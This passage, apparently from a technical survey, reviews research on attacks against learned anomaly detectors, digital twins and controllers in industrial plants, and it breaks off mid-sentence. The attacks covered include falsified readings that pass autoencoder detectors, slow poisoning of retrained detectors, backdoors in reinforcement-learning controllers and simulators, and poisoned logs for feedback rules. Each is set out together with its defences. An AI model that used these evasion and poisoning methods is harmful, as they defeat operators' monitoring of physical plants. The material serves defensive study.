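An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. Developers train it on normal readings until it rebuilds those accurately. The detector then measures how badly the network rebuilds each new set of readings. If $y_i$ is the reading of sensor $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the rebuilt value and $n$ the number of sensors, the reconstruction error is

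$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2.$$

The pipe with two flow meters shows why this works. The meters always nearly agree, so one number can represent both. The simplest autoencoder, a linear one with one number in the middle, learns to return the average of the two readings twice. It rebuilds 10.1 and 9.9 as 10.0 and 10.0, with a mean squared error of 0.01. If a fault changes the readings to 12.1 and 9.9, it returns 11.0 twice and the error rises to 1.21. The differences between the readings and the rebuilt values are the same as the residuals in the power grid's bad data test, although nobody gave the program an equation for the pipe.

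It also misses the same attacks. If an attacker adds 2 litres to both readings, the autoencoder rebuilds 12.1 and 11.9 as 12.0 and 12.0, and the error is 0.01 again. A larger, nonlinear network might give a bigger error if the pipe never carried 12 litres during training. That would restrict the attacker to values seen in training, but it would also cause false alarms when the plant runs in a new way.

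Engineers usually set the threshold from the data as well. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks on a detector whose threshold is the 99.5th percentile of the reconstruction error on the training records, so one record in 200 exceeds it by design. With a reading every second, that would mean 432 readings above the threshold each day. The detector averages the error over a window, 60 seconds in one test, to prevent most of these from becoming alarms.

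### Readings altered to pass the detector

Erba and colleagues considered an attacker who is already disturbing the process and tries to hide this from the monitoring computer by changing the readings the PLCs send it. The false readings have to fit the plant's usual patterns, and the attacker has to calculate them before the next reading is due.

They designed one method for an attacker who knows the detector completely and another for one who knows only its general type. In the first, the attacker's program finds the sensor with the largest reconstruction error, tries other values from that sensor's normal range and keeps one that lowers the overall error. It repeats this until the error falls below the threshold or it runs out of attempts. In the second, the attacker records normal traffic and trains a separate autoencoder on it, which then makes abnormal readings look more like normal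 operation. The program then rounds each pump's status to on or off and sets the speed to zero for any pump that is off.

The researchers tested both methods and ordinary replay on two water distribution systems. BATADAL is a simulated network with 43 signals, recorded every 15 minutes. WADI (Water Distribution) is a physical testbed in Singapore, and they used 82 of its signals, recorded every second. The table gives the detector's recall, which is the share of attack time steps that it flagged.

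| Attacker's method | Signals the attacker can change | Recall, BATADAL | Recall, WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | none | 60% | 68% |
| Replay | all | 0% | 7% |
| Search with a known detector | all | 14% | 7% |
| Attacker's own autoencoder | all | 14% | 31% |
| Replay | those of one PLC | 36% | 64% |
| Search with a known detector | those of one PLC | 34% | 12% |
| Attacker's own autoencoder | those of one PLC | 34% | 36% |

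Replay was the best method for an attacker who controlled every signal, and it required no calculation. It became unreliable when the attacker could replay only some signals, because a tank level from three days ago may not match the present flow through the pumps. In one series of BATADAL tests, the detector on average flagged more of the attack with partial replay than with no concealment, until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 signals. The choice of signals also mattered, since replaying only those of a single PLC still lowered recall.

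The other methods account for relations between signals, so they need less access. On WADI, changing 4 of the 82 signals reduced recall from 68 to 12 percent. An attacker who could read and change only the signals of one PLC still reduced it to 45 percent with an autoencoder. With full access to the signals, an autoencoder trained on only about 16 hours of normal WADI operation reduced recall to 24 percent. On BATADAL, the same method also worked against detectors built from two other kinds of neural network, so keeping the detector's design secret gives a defender little protection.

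Recall counts time steps rather than attacks, and a single alarm may be enough to alert the staff, so a recall of 12 percent doesn't mean that 88 percent of attacks went unnoticed. The detector was also mediocre without any concealment, missing about a third of the attack time steps on WADI.

A live trial on WADI comes closer to what an operator would experience. In seven hours of normal operation, the detector raised two false alarms of ten minutes each. The researchers then manipulated the plant's actuators in five ways, and the detector caught four. When they also altered the readings, with control of all the signals, it caught none. The autoencoder calculated each false set of readings in about 5 milliseconds, well within the 10 seconds between the plant's updates.

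Explicit physical rules do not necessarily expose such readings. *ConAML* (2020) studied an attacker whose false flow readings on SWaT had to satisfy linear inequalities that follow from the plant's layout. For example, a branch pipe cannot carry more than the pipe that feeds it. The attacker trained a substitute for the defender's model on separate data and still found flow readings that passed the learned detector. Inequalities like these still allow a wide range of readings.

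Image classifiers resist similar attacks better if developers include altered examples in the training data. Erba and colleagues argue that this remedy does not apply to these detectors, because they learn only from data on normal operation. They expect that authenticating every sensor signal would stop the attack but hinder normal operation.

### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

Kravchik and colleagues gave their attacker less freedom. The PLC and the detector receive the same false readings, so the attacker cannot mislead the controller while sending normal-looking readings to the detector. A large falsification would set off the alarm, so the attacker first alters the readings that operators will use to retrain the detector, so that the retrained detector will accept the falsification.

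Suppose the tank's detector tolerates a difference of 60 millimetres between a reading and its rebuilt value, and the attacker wants to report a level 200 millimetres too low so that the tank overfills. The attacker starts with readings that are 50 millimetres too low. They cause no alarm, so they enter the training data, and the retrained detector rebuilds them accurately. The attacker then sends readings that are 100 millimetres too low, and later 150. After three rounds of retraining, a reading that is 200 millimetres too low differs from its rebuilt value by only 50 millimetres, which is within the tolerance.

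In practice the detector also trains on older, true readings, and it must continue to accept normal operation or its false alarms will give the attacker away. Kravchik and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem: find false records that hide the planned attack after retraining, while neither those records nor normal ones cause an alarm. At each time step $k$, their detector takes the largest error among the sensors and compares the smallest of these values in a window of $W+1$ steps with the threshold $\tau$:

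$$\min_{k=t-W,\dots,t}\;\max_i\left|\hat{y}_{k,i}-y_{k,i}\right| > \tau.$$

They solved the problem in two ways. The interpolation method, as in the tank example, moves the readings halfway towards the planned attack, retrains a copy of the detector and tests the result. If there is an alarm, it tries a smaller step. The back-gradient method runs the training backwards to calculate how each false reading would change the detector, then adjusts the readings accordingly.

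The researchers chose seven attacks that falsify a tank's level sensor for the test on SWaT data. Each time, they allowed at most 300 attempts to make the detector accept the attack. The table shows the effect of sequence length, the number of consecutive time steps the autoencoder reconstructs together.

| Sequence length | Attacks hidden by interpolation, of 7 | Attacks hidden by the back-gradient method, of 7 |
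|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 20 | 6 | 5 |
| 30 | 6 | 4 |

Longer sequences made poisoning harder, and the attacks that still succeeded usually took more false data. Interpolation needed between 1 and 11 poisoned samples, each a stretch of readings, for sequences of 2, and between 5 and 39 for sequences of 30. The detector's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, was only slightly lower with longer sequences, at 0.846 for single steps and 0.824 for sequences of 40.

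A tighter threshold also helped. The researchers usually set it at 0.2, a fifth of the range to which they had scaled the readings. They found that 0.05 would have caused no false alarms on the SWaT data, and that poisoning became impossible below a certain threshold. They also tried pairing two detectors with different sequence lengths on artificial signals, so that either could raise the alarm. To hide an attack half as large as the signal's normal range, an attacker needed 8 poisoned samples against one detector, 5 against the other and 62 against both.

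These results are for a capable attacker under favourable conditions, who knew the detector's internal weights and when the operators would retrain it. In the tests with artificial signals, each attempt took 28 to 84 seconds on a rented server, which is too slow to calculate false readings while the plant runs. The researchers also used recorded data, whereas in a running plant the controller would react to a falsified level by moving valves and pumps, which would change the other readings too.

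An earlier paper, Kravchik and Shabtai's *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), reached the more optimistic conclusion that such detectors resist poisoning better than learned malware detectors or image classifiers. A later journal version, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), added a simulated chemical plant that responds to its controllers, and stressed how difficult such a system is to poison. Together, the three papers suggest that slow poisoning of a retrained detector is possible but takes patience and good knowledge of the plant.

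### A backdoor in fault detection

An attacker who can interfere with a detector's training can plant a backdoor instead of shifting which readings the detector treats as normal. In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) did this to a program that identifies faults on a simulated 123-bus power distribution grid. The program compares a snapshot of the grid's readings with short written descriptions of possible conditions and chooses the closest match. Its training data covered normal operation, overvoltage and voltage drops.

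The attacker adds a second neural network, the trigger generator, to the training process. The generator makes small changes to some of the fault-free records, which keep their correct "no fault" label. Both networks train together, so the fault detector learns to associate these changes with the absence of a fault. After deployment, the attacker passes the readings of a real fault through the generator, and the detector reports no fault.

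The backdoor worked with 10 percent of the training data poisoned, and became more effective as that share increased. Accuracy on readings without the trigger fell only slightly, from 87 to 84 percent. An owner would probably not notice the drop without a clean version of the same detector to compare against. Checking the labels would not reveal the backdoor either, because they are all correct.

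The attacker needs extensive access, including a role in training and control of some live readings. The trigger generator is trained only to keep its changes small, not to obey circuit laws. Jean and Kuniyilh did not test whether a bad data test would flag the altered readings. If the trigger violates those laws, such a test would have an advantage over the learned detector, because its equations are not fitted to the poisoned records and so cannot acquire a backdoor from them.

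### Checking a learned twin with a mass balance

A plant can use a learned model for its accuracy and a simple equation to check it. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues did this in the digital twin of SWaT from which the first section took its mass balance. The twin is an LSTM network that receives the last 50 seconds of readings and commands and forecasts the next 10. Physics enters it first during training, where the program minimises

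$$\text{mean squared forecast error} + 0.5\sum_{\text{tanks}}\left|q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}} - \frac{\Delta V}{T_s}\right|.$$

Here $\Delta V$ is the change in a tank's volume during one sampling period $T_s$. The second term penalises forecasts in which water appears or vanishes. Without it, the mean squared control error in their tests rose from 0.048 to 0.180, and the plant left its safe limits twice in 50 runs instead of never.

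A penalty during training does not guarantee a trustworthy twin, especially if an attacker has falsified some of the training records. The design therefore includes a monitor that calculates the mass-balance residual $r$ from the live readings and commands, without using the twin. It compares this with $d$, the largest difference between the twin's forecasts and the sensor readings. The threshold for $r$ is still 0.35 cubic metres per hour. The threshold for $d$ is 5 percent of a variable's safe range, or 15 millimetres for the tank's level.

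| Twin and sensors | Mass balance | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| agree | holds | no sign of an attack |
| agree | fails | falsified readings that the twin has learned to reproduce |
| disagree, within an hour | holds | a faulty or poisoned twin |
| disagree, over weeks | holds | an outdated twin that needs maintenance |
| disagree | fails | not covered by either poisoning rule |

Suppose an attacker has poisoned the twin so that it forecasts a steady level while the valve is open and the pump is running. If the attacker then freezes the level reading, the twin's forecast matches the sensor, but the mass-balance residual is 0.7, so the first rule raises an alarm. If the readings are true and the poisoned twin suddenly forecasts a level 20 millimetres too low, the mass balance holds and the second rule flags the twin as faulty. The combination in the last row could come from a leak or from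 a crude false reading that the twin has not learned. An ordinary residual alarm would detect it but not identify the cause.

In the test of these rules, the attacker could poison 10 percent of the records used for retraining. An attack counted as successful if the poisoned twin then approved an action that took the plant outside its safe limits. The success rate was 78.5 percent without the rules and 12.1 percent, or about one attack in eight, with them. The paper reports 100 trials for each type of attack, which would give whole percentages, so the digits after the decimal point deserve little weight, but the reduction is still large.

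Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues state that the rules do not cover an attacker who knows the mass balance and alters the sensor readings and command logs together. Such an attacker could open the tank's valve and stop the pump, but log the valve as closed and the pump as off, while holding the reported level at 650 millimetres. The reported volume would not change and the logged flows would be zero, so the residual would be zero. A twin that received the same false data would also forecast a steady level. Because the tank's floor area is only 1.5 square metres, the true level would reach 800 millimetres in less than six minutes.

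The paper excludes this case because it requires access to both the historian and the control logic. But the attackers behind Stuxnet had such control over a plant's PLCs, so operators who expect a determined attacker need another defence. The paper suggests comparing the level sensor with a level calculated from flow measurements, which would reveal the attack if the attacker cannot falsify the flow meters. It also suggests an alarm for when the rate of change in volume itself changes too quickly, but this would not detect a reading that the attacker holds steady.

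Wear could also trigger a false alarm under the first rule. If the tank's pump loses a fifth of its capacity, the outflow falls from 1.8 to 1.44 cubic metres per hour. The true rise is then 1.06 instead of 0.7, so the residual is 0.36, just above the threshold. A twin retrained on recent data would match the sensor readings, so the rule would wrongly report them as falsified. The researchers tested the twin with outdated equipment data but did not change the simulated plant, so they do not know how the poisoning alarms behave when equipment wears out.

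The twin in this system also has a narrower job than the decision modules in the earlier sections, because it approves changes to the computer network rather than the commands of a learned plant controller. The system changes the network addresses of the plant's devices every few minutes to confuse intruders who are searching for targets. A badly timed change can delay a message to a valve or pump, so the twin first forecasts whether the plant can tolerate the delay. The tank's forecast level must stay at least 41 millimetres inside the alarm limits, which includes a 30-millimetre safety margin and 11 millimetres for forecast error. An intruder who already has a PLC's real address can still send it a harmful command.

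The paper notes that the same mass-balance check could monitor plant commands, but nobody has shown that the reported success rates would carry over. All the tests used an emulated network and a simulated plant. No unsafe states occurred in 50 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 5.8 percent per run, at 95 percent confidence.

### How much a conservation law restricts an attacker

Several of the same researchers measured the value of a physical constraint more directly in a study of pedestrian counters in Melbourne. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, treat people on streets much like water in pipes. Everyone who walks into a junction must walk out again, except those who enter or leave a building, station or car park there. Their twin estimates the flow on 9,842 street segments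 from 58 counters and calculates an alarm score

$$z = e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e + \lambda\left\|B\hat{\phi}-\hat{s}\right\|^2.$$

The first term is the scaled prediction error. In the second, $\hat{\phi}$ is the estimated flow, $B$ subtracts the flow out of each junction from the flow in, and $\hat{s}$ is the estimated number of people who enter or leave the street network at each junction. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a violation of conservation counts. The researchers then gave an attacker full knowledge of the twin and let it search for the most damaging false counts that would cause no alarm, once with the conservation term and once without.

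With one falsified counter and no conservation term, the attacker could make the twin misplace 9.4 percent of all pedestrian traffic. Adding the term cut this by 54 percent, to 4.3 percent. With 20 falsified counters, the attacker could make the twin misplace 62.8 percent of traffic without the term, and adding it cut this by only 19 percent. An attacker who controls many counters can invent a complete flow of people that obeys the conservation law, just as an attacker on a power grid can invent a state that obeys the circuit laws.

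With five falsified counters, the conservation term reduced the damage by 39 percent when it used the real street layout. When the researchers instead connected nearby streets regardless of whether people could walk between them, the reduction fell to 9 percent, although the detector still caught simple attacks almost as well. Using the term only in training reduced the damage by 15 percent, and using it only in the alarm score reduced it by 21 percent, so a plant that trains its twin with a physical penalty should also monitor the residual while the twin is running.

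These percentages do not transfer to an industrial plant, because only 1.18 percent of the street segments had a counter, which gave the attacker far more freedom than a well-metered plant would. The search may also have missed worse attacks, so the reductions are only estimates.

### What a conformal guarantee promises

The study does offer a guarantee of another kind, about false alarms. Conformal calibration sets the threshold from scores that the detector produced during a period without attacks and that its developers did not use for training. If there are $n$ such scores and the operators accept a false alarm probability of $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

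$$\left\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\right\rceil$$

when the scores are sorted from smallest to largest. With 999 hourly scores and $\alpha = 0.01$, this is the 990th.

If the next hour is like the 999 calibration hours, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 990th calibration score only if it takes one of the top ten places, which has a probability of 1 percent. This holds for any detector and any noise distribution. The 99.5th percentile used in the detector that Erba and colleagues attacked offers no such guarantee, because it comes from training records, which a network usually reconstructs better than new ones.

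The guarantee covers only false alarms. A program that ignored the readings and raised an alarm at random in 1 percent of hours would satisfy it. The guarantee also holds only on average, so false alarms may be much more common on a holiday than on an ordinary day. It does not limit the damage from an attacker who stays below the threshold.

The guarantee on the false-alarm rate no longer holds when new readings stop resembling the calibration readings. It requires the readings to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling the order of the hours would not change their joint probability. Seasons, trends and equipment changes all violate this condition. In Melbourne, a threshold calibrated on half a year of data to give a false-alarm rate of 1 percent gave 2.4 percent over the next two years, or about 210 false alarms a year instead of 88.

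To correct for this, Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues adjusted the threshold as the detector ran. After each hour $t$, the program updates the false alarm probability from which it calculates the next threshold:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if there was an alarm and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. An alarm lowers $\alpha_t$ and so raises the threshold, while a quiet hour lowers it slightly. This brought the false alarm rate to 1.1 percent. The long-run rate then approaches the target even if conditions change, but the guarantee no longer holds for any particular hour.

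During the pandemic, the counts fell to about a tenth of their usual level without any attack. In the first month, the fixed conformal threshold flagged 68 percent of hours and the adaptive one flagged 42 percent. The adaptive threshold took 19 days to recover, and the fixed one took 88. A detector could have similar trouble when a plant shuts down half its production, unless engineers recalibrate it or suspend it for the transition.

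Adaptation also makes the detector less sensitive during a long attack. The update treats every alarm as false, so an attack that keeps causing alarms will raise the threshold until alarms become rare. Operators can prevent this by pausing updates while they investigate, but this also delays recovery after a harmless change.

The guarantee also requires clean calibration data, and no test can prove that the data are clean. With 999 scores and a target of 1 percent, an attacker who falsifies ten calibration records to give them very high scores can raise the threshold as high as they like. Auditing the archive might reveal such extreme records, but smaller changes to more records would be harder to notice. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues call the assumption of clean calibration data the weakest link in their method. The operators need a protected copy of the data from the calibration period,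 stored where an attacker who reaches the historian cannot change it.

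## Poisoned training data for controllers, 2019 to 2026

An attacker who poisons a controller can affect physical equipment more directly than one who poisons a detector or a digital twin. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) points out that a backdoor in a controller changes the commands that the machinery carries out, rather than producing a wrong label as it would in a classifier.

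How useful a physical model is against such attacks depends on how the developers obtained the controller. If the controller learned by trial and error, its rule is spread over thousands of weights that nobody can read, so the physical model is mainly useful for checking commands. If an engineer computed a feedback rule from a log, the engineer can also use the physical model to test the log and the rule.

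### Backdoors in controllers trained by trial and error

Much of the research on backdoors in reinforcement learning builds on TrojDRL, an attack that Kiourti and colleagues published in 2019. The attacker picks a small share of the training steps, adds a trigger to the readings in those steps and changes the reward that follows. For example, the water tank's controller might normally earn more reward the less it spends on pumping. In the poisoned steps, it would earn a very high reward for opening the valve and a very low one for anything else. The controller then learns to run the tank cheaply, but also to open the valve whenever the trigger appears in its readings.

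The backdoor barely affects normal performance because the trigger never occurs in normal operation. Later attacks needed less false data. In *SleeperNets* (2024), the attacker waits until a training episode ends and uses its outcome to choose the false rewards. This required poisoning less than 0.05 percent of the training data in simulated tasks that included robot navigation and driving. Earlier attacks also used extremely large false rewards, which a developer could find by checking for implausible values. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attack that keeps the rewards within realistic limits and also manipulates the program's actions.

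An active backdoor can make a controller perform worse than one that acts at random. In *UNIDOOR* (2025), every run of a pole-balancing task failed while the backdoor was active. In another task, the average score fell from 238 to −859, far below the score for random actions.

An attacker on a real plant may control only some of the controller's inputs. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, using a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and a laser rangefinder. The attacker could place a printed patch in view of the camera but could not alter the distance readings, so the controller received the same patch with many different distances. Three earlier attacks succeeded in 21 to 57 percent of trials, while an attack that used many variants of the patch during training succeeded in 83.5 percent. Without the patch, the robot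 with the poisoned controller still reached its goal in 89.1 percent of trials, compared with 91.1 percent for a clean controller. Protecting some of a plant's sensors may therefore make a trigger on the others less reliable, but it does not rule out a successful attack.

### Untrusted simulators

Most of this training takes place in a simulator, often one that the developers did not write. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls the simulator can poison the training without any other access. The attacker does not see the rewards, which the developers' software can compute from the simulated readings.

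In their attack, called Daze, the simulator adds the trigger to the readings it returns in a small share of steps. If the program responds with the attacker's chosen command, the simulator returns the same readings without the trigger, and training continues as before. If it gives any other command, the simulator carries out random commands for the next few steps instead of the program's own.

Random commands are a poor way to do almost any task. If $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the program can expect after giving command $a$ in state $s$, at least one command satisfies

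$$Q(s,a) \geq \mathbb{E}_{a'}[Q(s,a')],$$

where the right side is the average over randomly chosen commands $a'$. Unless all commands are equally good, some are better than this average, so the program loses reward whenever the simulator acts at random. To maximise its reward, it has to obey the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues proved that if acting at random is never optimal, any policy that is optimal in the poisoned simulator always obeys the trigger and is also optimal for the real task.

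The table compares Daze with versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets that could read and change the rewards. It shows how often the controller's command was close to the attacker's when the trigger was present, and how much reward the controller earned when the trigger was absent.

| Simulated robot task | Obeys trigger, Daze | Obeys trigger, TrojDRL | Obeys trigger, SleeperNets | Normal reward, Daze | Normal reward, no poisoning |
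|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running) | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher (moving an arm) | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Crossing an intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 | 238 |
| Carrying a ball | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 | 441 |

In the first three tasks, Daze added the trigger in 1 percent of training steps. In the hopping task, it used random commands in another 0.3 percent of steps. The researchers also ran the last two controllers on real robots. Without the trigger, the first robot crossed the intersection safely and the second delivered its ball to a table. With the trigger, the first drove into another robot, and the second turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball.

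Rathbun and colleagues know of no existing defence that applies directly. Some defences look for triggers by comparing new inputs with clean training data, but a developer with a poisoned simulator has no clean data. The researchers recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code developers can inspect, although inspection may miss the attack.

Plant developers could also test the simulator with a physical model. Suppose the program commands the tank's valve to close and its pump to run, but the simulator opens the valve without reporting it. The mass balance predicts that the volume will fall by 1.8 cubic metres per hour, but the simulated volume rises by 0.7. The residual is 2.5, about seven times the threshold of 0.35. However, many simulators are designed to vary their physics so that the controller will work despite differences between the simulation and the real plant. This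 variation may also cause large residuals when the simulator has not been poisoned.

A learned simulator is harder to inspect because its behaviour comes from trained weights. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who poisons such a simulator before releasing it. Victims then use it to train a controller with their own rewards and clean data.

The simulator converts each camera image into an internal state and predicts how a command will change that state. The poisoned version converts every image containing the trigger into one particular state. For that state, it predicts that the attacker's command will keep the situation stable and that any other command will lead to a bad state that is hard to leave. A controller trained in this simulator learns to give the attacker's command in that state, even though the trigger never appears during its training.

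In the strongest settings, the backdoor worked at every triggered step. The controller kept at least about 75 percent of its success on normal tasks, and tests on clean data did not reliably distinguish poisoned simulators from clean ones. Moderate retraining on clean data could leave the backdoor in place, and heavier retraining removed it only after making normal control much worse. The attack has to suit the type of controller the victim uses. The researchers did not test printed or other physical triggers. A plant that trains its controller in a digital twin from an outside supplier faces a similar risk.

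### Unsafe commands and wasteful ones

A check on commands can stop a dangerous command whatever its cause, including a backdoor. But it tests only whether the plant will stay safe, so a command that wastes energy or wears out equipment can pass.

Safe reinforcement learning treats performance and safety as separate quantities. The program earns rewards for doing its task well and incurs costs for breaking safety rules, and it has to solve

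$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{such that} \quad V_c^\pi \leq \kappa,$$

where $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the expected total reward and cost under policy $\pi$, and $\kappa$ is the highest acceptable cost. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNAct*, designed a backdoor that pushes the cost above $\kappa$ without reducing the reward. Operators who judged the controller only by its efficiency would not notice, but a check on commands is meant to catch this kind of attack. It would miss the opposite kind, which lowers the reward while the cost stays within its limit.

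Suppose the trigger makes the tank's controller alternately raise and lower the water level by 40 millimetres, with one command every six minutes. The decision module described earlier accepts a command if the Lyapunov function $V$ is at most 18,900 at the next state. $V$ alternates between 6,400 and 5,440, so the module accepts every command. The water level moves between 650 and 690 millimetres, far from both alarm limits, but the valve changes position 240 times a day and wears out early.

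Wei, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Planning Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in MDPs with Observation-Based Triggers*, let the attacker pursue any goal that a reward function can express, including goals other than ruining the victim's performance. Until the attack starts, the backdoored policy performs almost optimally. The trigger is a slight change in how the plant behaves, such as a motor that runs a little out of step. The change is small enough to look like random variation in limited data, so it would probably also stay below the threshold of a residual check.

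Operators can look for waste by comparing the plant's running costs with the physical model's prediction or with what the plant would have cost to run under the backup. This comparison is less precise than a safety limit. The learned policy at the Darmstadt factory cost 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour more on the real heating network than in simulation, with no attacker involved. A backdoor that wasted one cent per kilowatt-hour would be hard to distinguish from that difference.

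### Backdoors in ordinary feedback rules

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a controller that has only a few adjustable numbers, called gains. *BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, presented in August 2026) demonstrated this on PID controllers and on linear feedback rules of the form $u = Kx$. Engineers often use operating records to choose the gains. The attacker falsifies these records so that the resulting controller strongly amplifies disturbances at one frequency, and a disturbance at that frequency then serves as the trigger.

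The researchers tested the attack on driver-assistance systems. When an attacker's car ahead sped up and slowed down in a fixed pattern, a car with backdoored cruise control crashed in every trial. Patches on the road made a car with a backdoored lane-keeping system drift until 62 percent of it was in the opposite lane. Neither failure occurred with clean controllers. A program that searches for failures in autonomous vehicles found only one crash in 30 trials, so ordinary testing could easily miss the backdoor.

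A simplified tank shows how a gain can contain such a weakness. Let $x$ be the level's deviation from its target and $d$ a disturbance caused by changing demand, and suppose each command takes full effect by the next step:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k + d_k, \qquad u_k = Kx_k.$$

Gains of −0.25 and −1.9 both make the tank stable, because they multiply a deviation by 0.75 and −0.9, respectively, at each step. The table shows the deviation's eventual size as a multiple of the disturbance.

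| Gain $K$ | Constant disturbance | Disturbance that changes sign at every step |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 4 | 0.57 |
| −1.9 | 0.53 | 10 |

With the gain of −1.9, the controller handles slow changes in demand better. But if demand alternately adds and removes 20 millimetres of water, the level swings 200 millimetres to either side of its target and passes both alarm limits. Engineers would probably notice this gain even if the trigger never occurred, because even a small deviation makes the level swing for a long time. Such a weakness is easier to hide in a more complex system.

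An engineer with a sound physical model can find the weakness without knowing the trigger by calculating the amplification at every frequency, and can reject the controller if the highest value is too large. Burbano and colleagues built a similar limit into one of their defences, which chooses the gains that work best on the available data while limiting the worst amplification that could occur if those data have been falsified. In several simulations with this defence, the attacker could not cause a crash.

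### Records that make every resulting controller fail

Between April and October 2026, three research groups published proofs about data poisoning against controllers that engineers compute directly from logged data. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can make the plant unstable without knowing either its equations or the engineer's design method. According to the paper, earlier attacks on such controllers assumed that the attacker knew both.

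As in the first section, the plant is linear with unknown $A$ and $B$, and the engineer computes a controller $u = Kx$ from a log of commands and states. The attacker can change only the recorded states. Digge and colleagues showed how to change them so that they seem to come from a plant with $A + \delta I$ in place of $A$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\delta$ is a number the attacker chooses. If the absolute value of $\delta$ is at least 2, every controller that stabilises the false plant makes the real one unstable.

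The proof uses eigenvalues, the factors by which certain patterns of deviation multiply at each step. A plant is stable if all its eigenvalues are smaller than one in magnitude. With the controller running, each eigenvalue $\tilde\lambda$ of the false plant equals an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the real plant plus $\delta$. The engineer has made sure that $|\tilde\lambda| < 1$, so

$$|\lambda| = |\tilde\lambda - \delta| \geq |\delta| - |\tilde\lambda| > |\delta| - 1 \geq 1.$$

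In the tank with an open outlet, a deviation shrinks to 0.9 of its size every six minutes without control. If $\delta = 2$, the factor appears to be 2.9 in the log. The engineer chooses a gain of −2.4, which seems to reduce the factor to 0.5, but the real factor becomes $0.9 - 2.4 = -1.5$. A level that starts 10 millimetres too high is 15 millimetres too low after one six-minute step and 22.5 millimetres too high after two, and it passes an alarm limit after seven steps, or 42 minutes. Any gain that stabilises the false tank makes the real one unstable, because the gain must lie between −3.9 and −1.9, which puts the real factor between −3 and −1.

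A uniform shift smaller than 2 cannot guarantee failure. With a shift of 1.5, the factor in the log is 2.4, and an engineer who happens to choose a gain of −1.65 gets a factor of 0.75 for the false tank and −0.75 for the real one, so both are stable.

Digge and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated chemical reactor with four state variables and a log of 15 time steps. The engineer's program used a method from *Formulas for Data-driven Control*, the source of the stability test in the first section. It reported a stabilising controller, but with that controller, all the eigenvalues of the reactor itself were larger than one in magnitude. The attack also worked with moderate measurement noise.

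An engineer can detect the falsified tank data with a rough physical bound. Water leaves an open outlet faster when the tank is fuller, so a deviation in level shrinks without any control, and the factor that multiplies it at each time step must lie between 0 and 1. An engineer who estimates a factor of 2.9 from the log can conclude that the records are wrong. The same test works for any plant that settles without control, because shifting its eigenvalues by at least 2 makes them all larger than one in magnitude. Engineers who compute a controller directly from the data may miss the error because they never estimate the factor.

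The false records may also look suspicious. With a factor of 2.9 per step and no commands, a deviation of 10 millimetres would appear to grow to 244 millimetres after three steps. In the reactor simulation, the difference between the false and true records grew exponentially. The attacker can avoid this growth by altering each pair of successive states separately, but the pairs then no longer form one continuous record.

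Digge and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can estimate how the controlled plant will behave might need a smaller change. With the tank, for example, the attacker might know that the engineer always aims for a factor of 0.5.

| Shift $\delta$ | Factor in the false log | Gain chosen | Real factor with control | Does the bound of 0 to 1 expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | −2.4 | −1.5 | yes |
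| −1.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 | yes |
| −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.1 | no |

The last attack passes the test and still makes the tank unstable. The engineer can prevent this by also using the bound to choose the gain. Any gain between −1 and 0 stabilises every tank whose factor lies between 0 and 1. With a gain of −0.5, the real closed-loop factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, whatever the log contains.

### Why a log cannot certify itself

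Better statistics cannot make up for a lack of physical knowledge. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) proved in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* that no test on a log alone can certify that the log is clean. They assume that the commands and some sensors' records are in protected storage and that an attacker can change the other records at will.

The proof shows that a clean log from one plant can be identical to a poisoned log from another. Suppose a tank's log contains readings from two sensors:

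| Sensor | First record | Second record | Third record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 620 | 640 |
| 2 | 300 | 310 | 320 |

One explanation is that sensor 2 reports half the level and all the records are true. Another is that sensor 2 reports one and a half times the level, so its true readings were 900, 930 and 960, and an attacker subtracted sensor 1's reading from each. Both explanations produce the same log, so a test that accepts the log when it is clean also accepts it when it is poisoned.

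In general, let $C_i$ describe what sensor $i$ measures. For any number $\alpha$ other than zero, the two plants and the attack are related by

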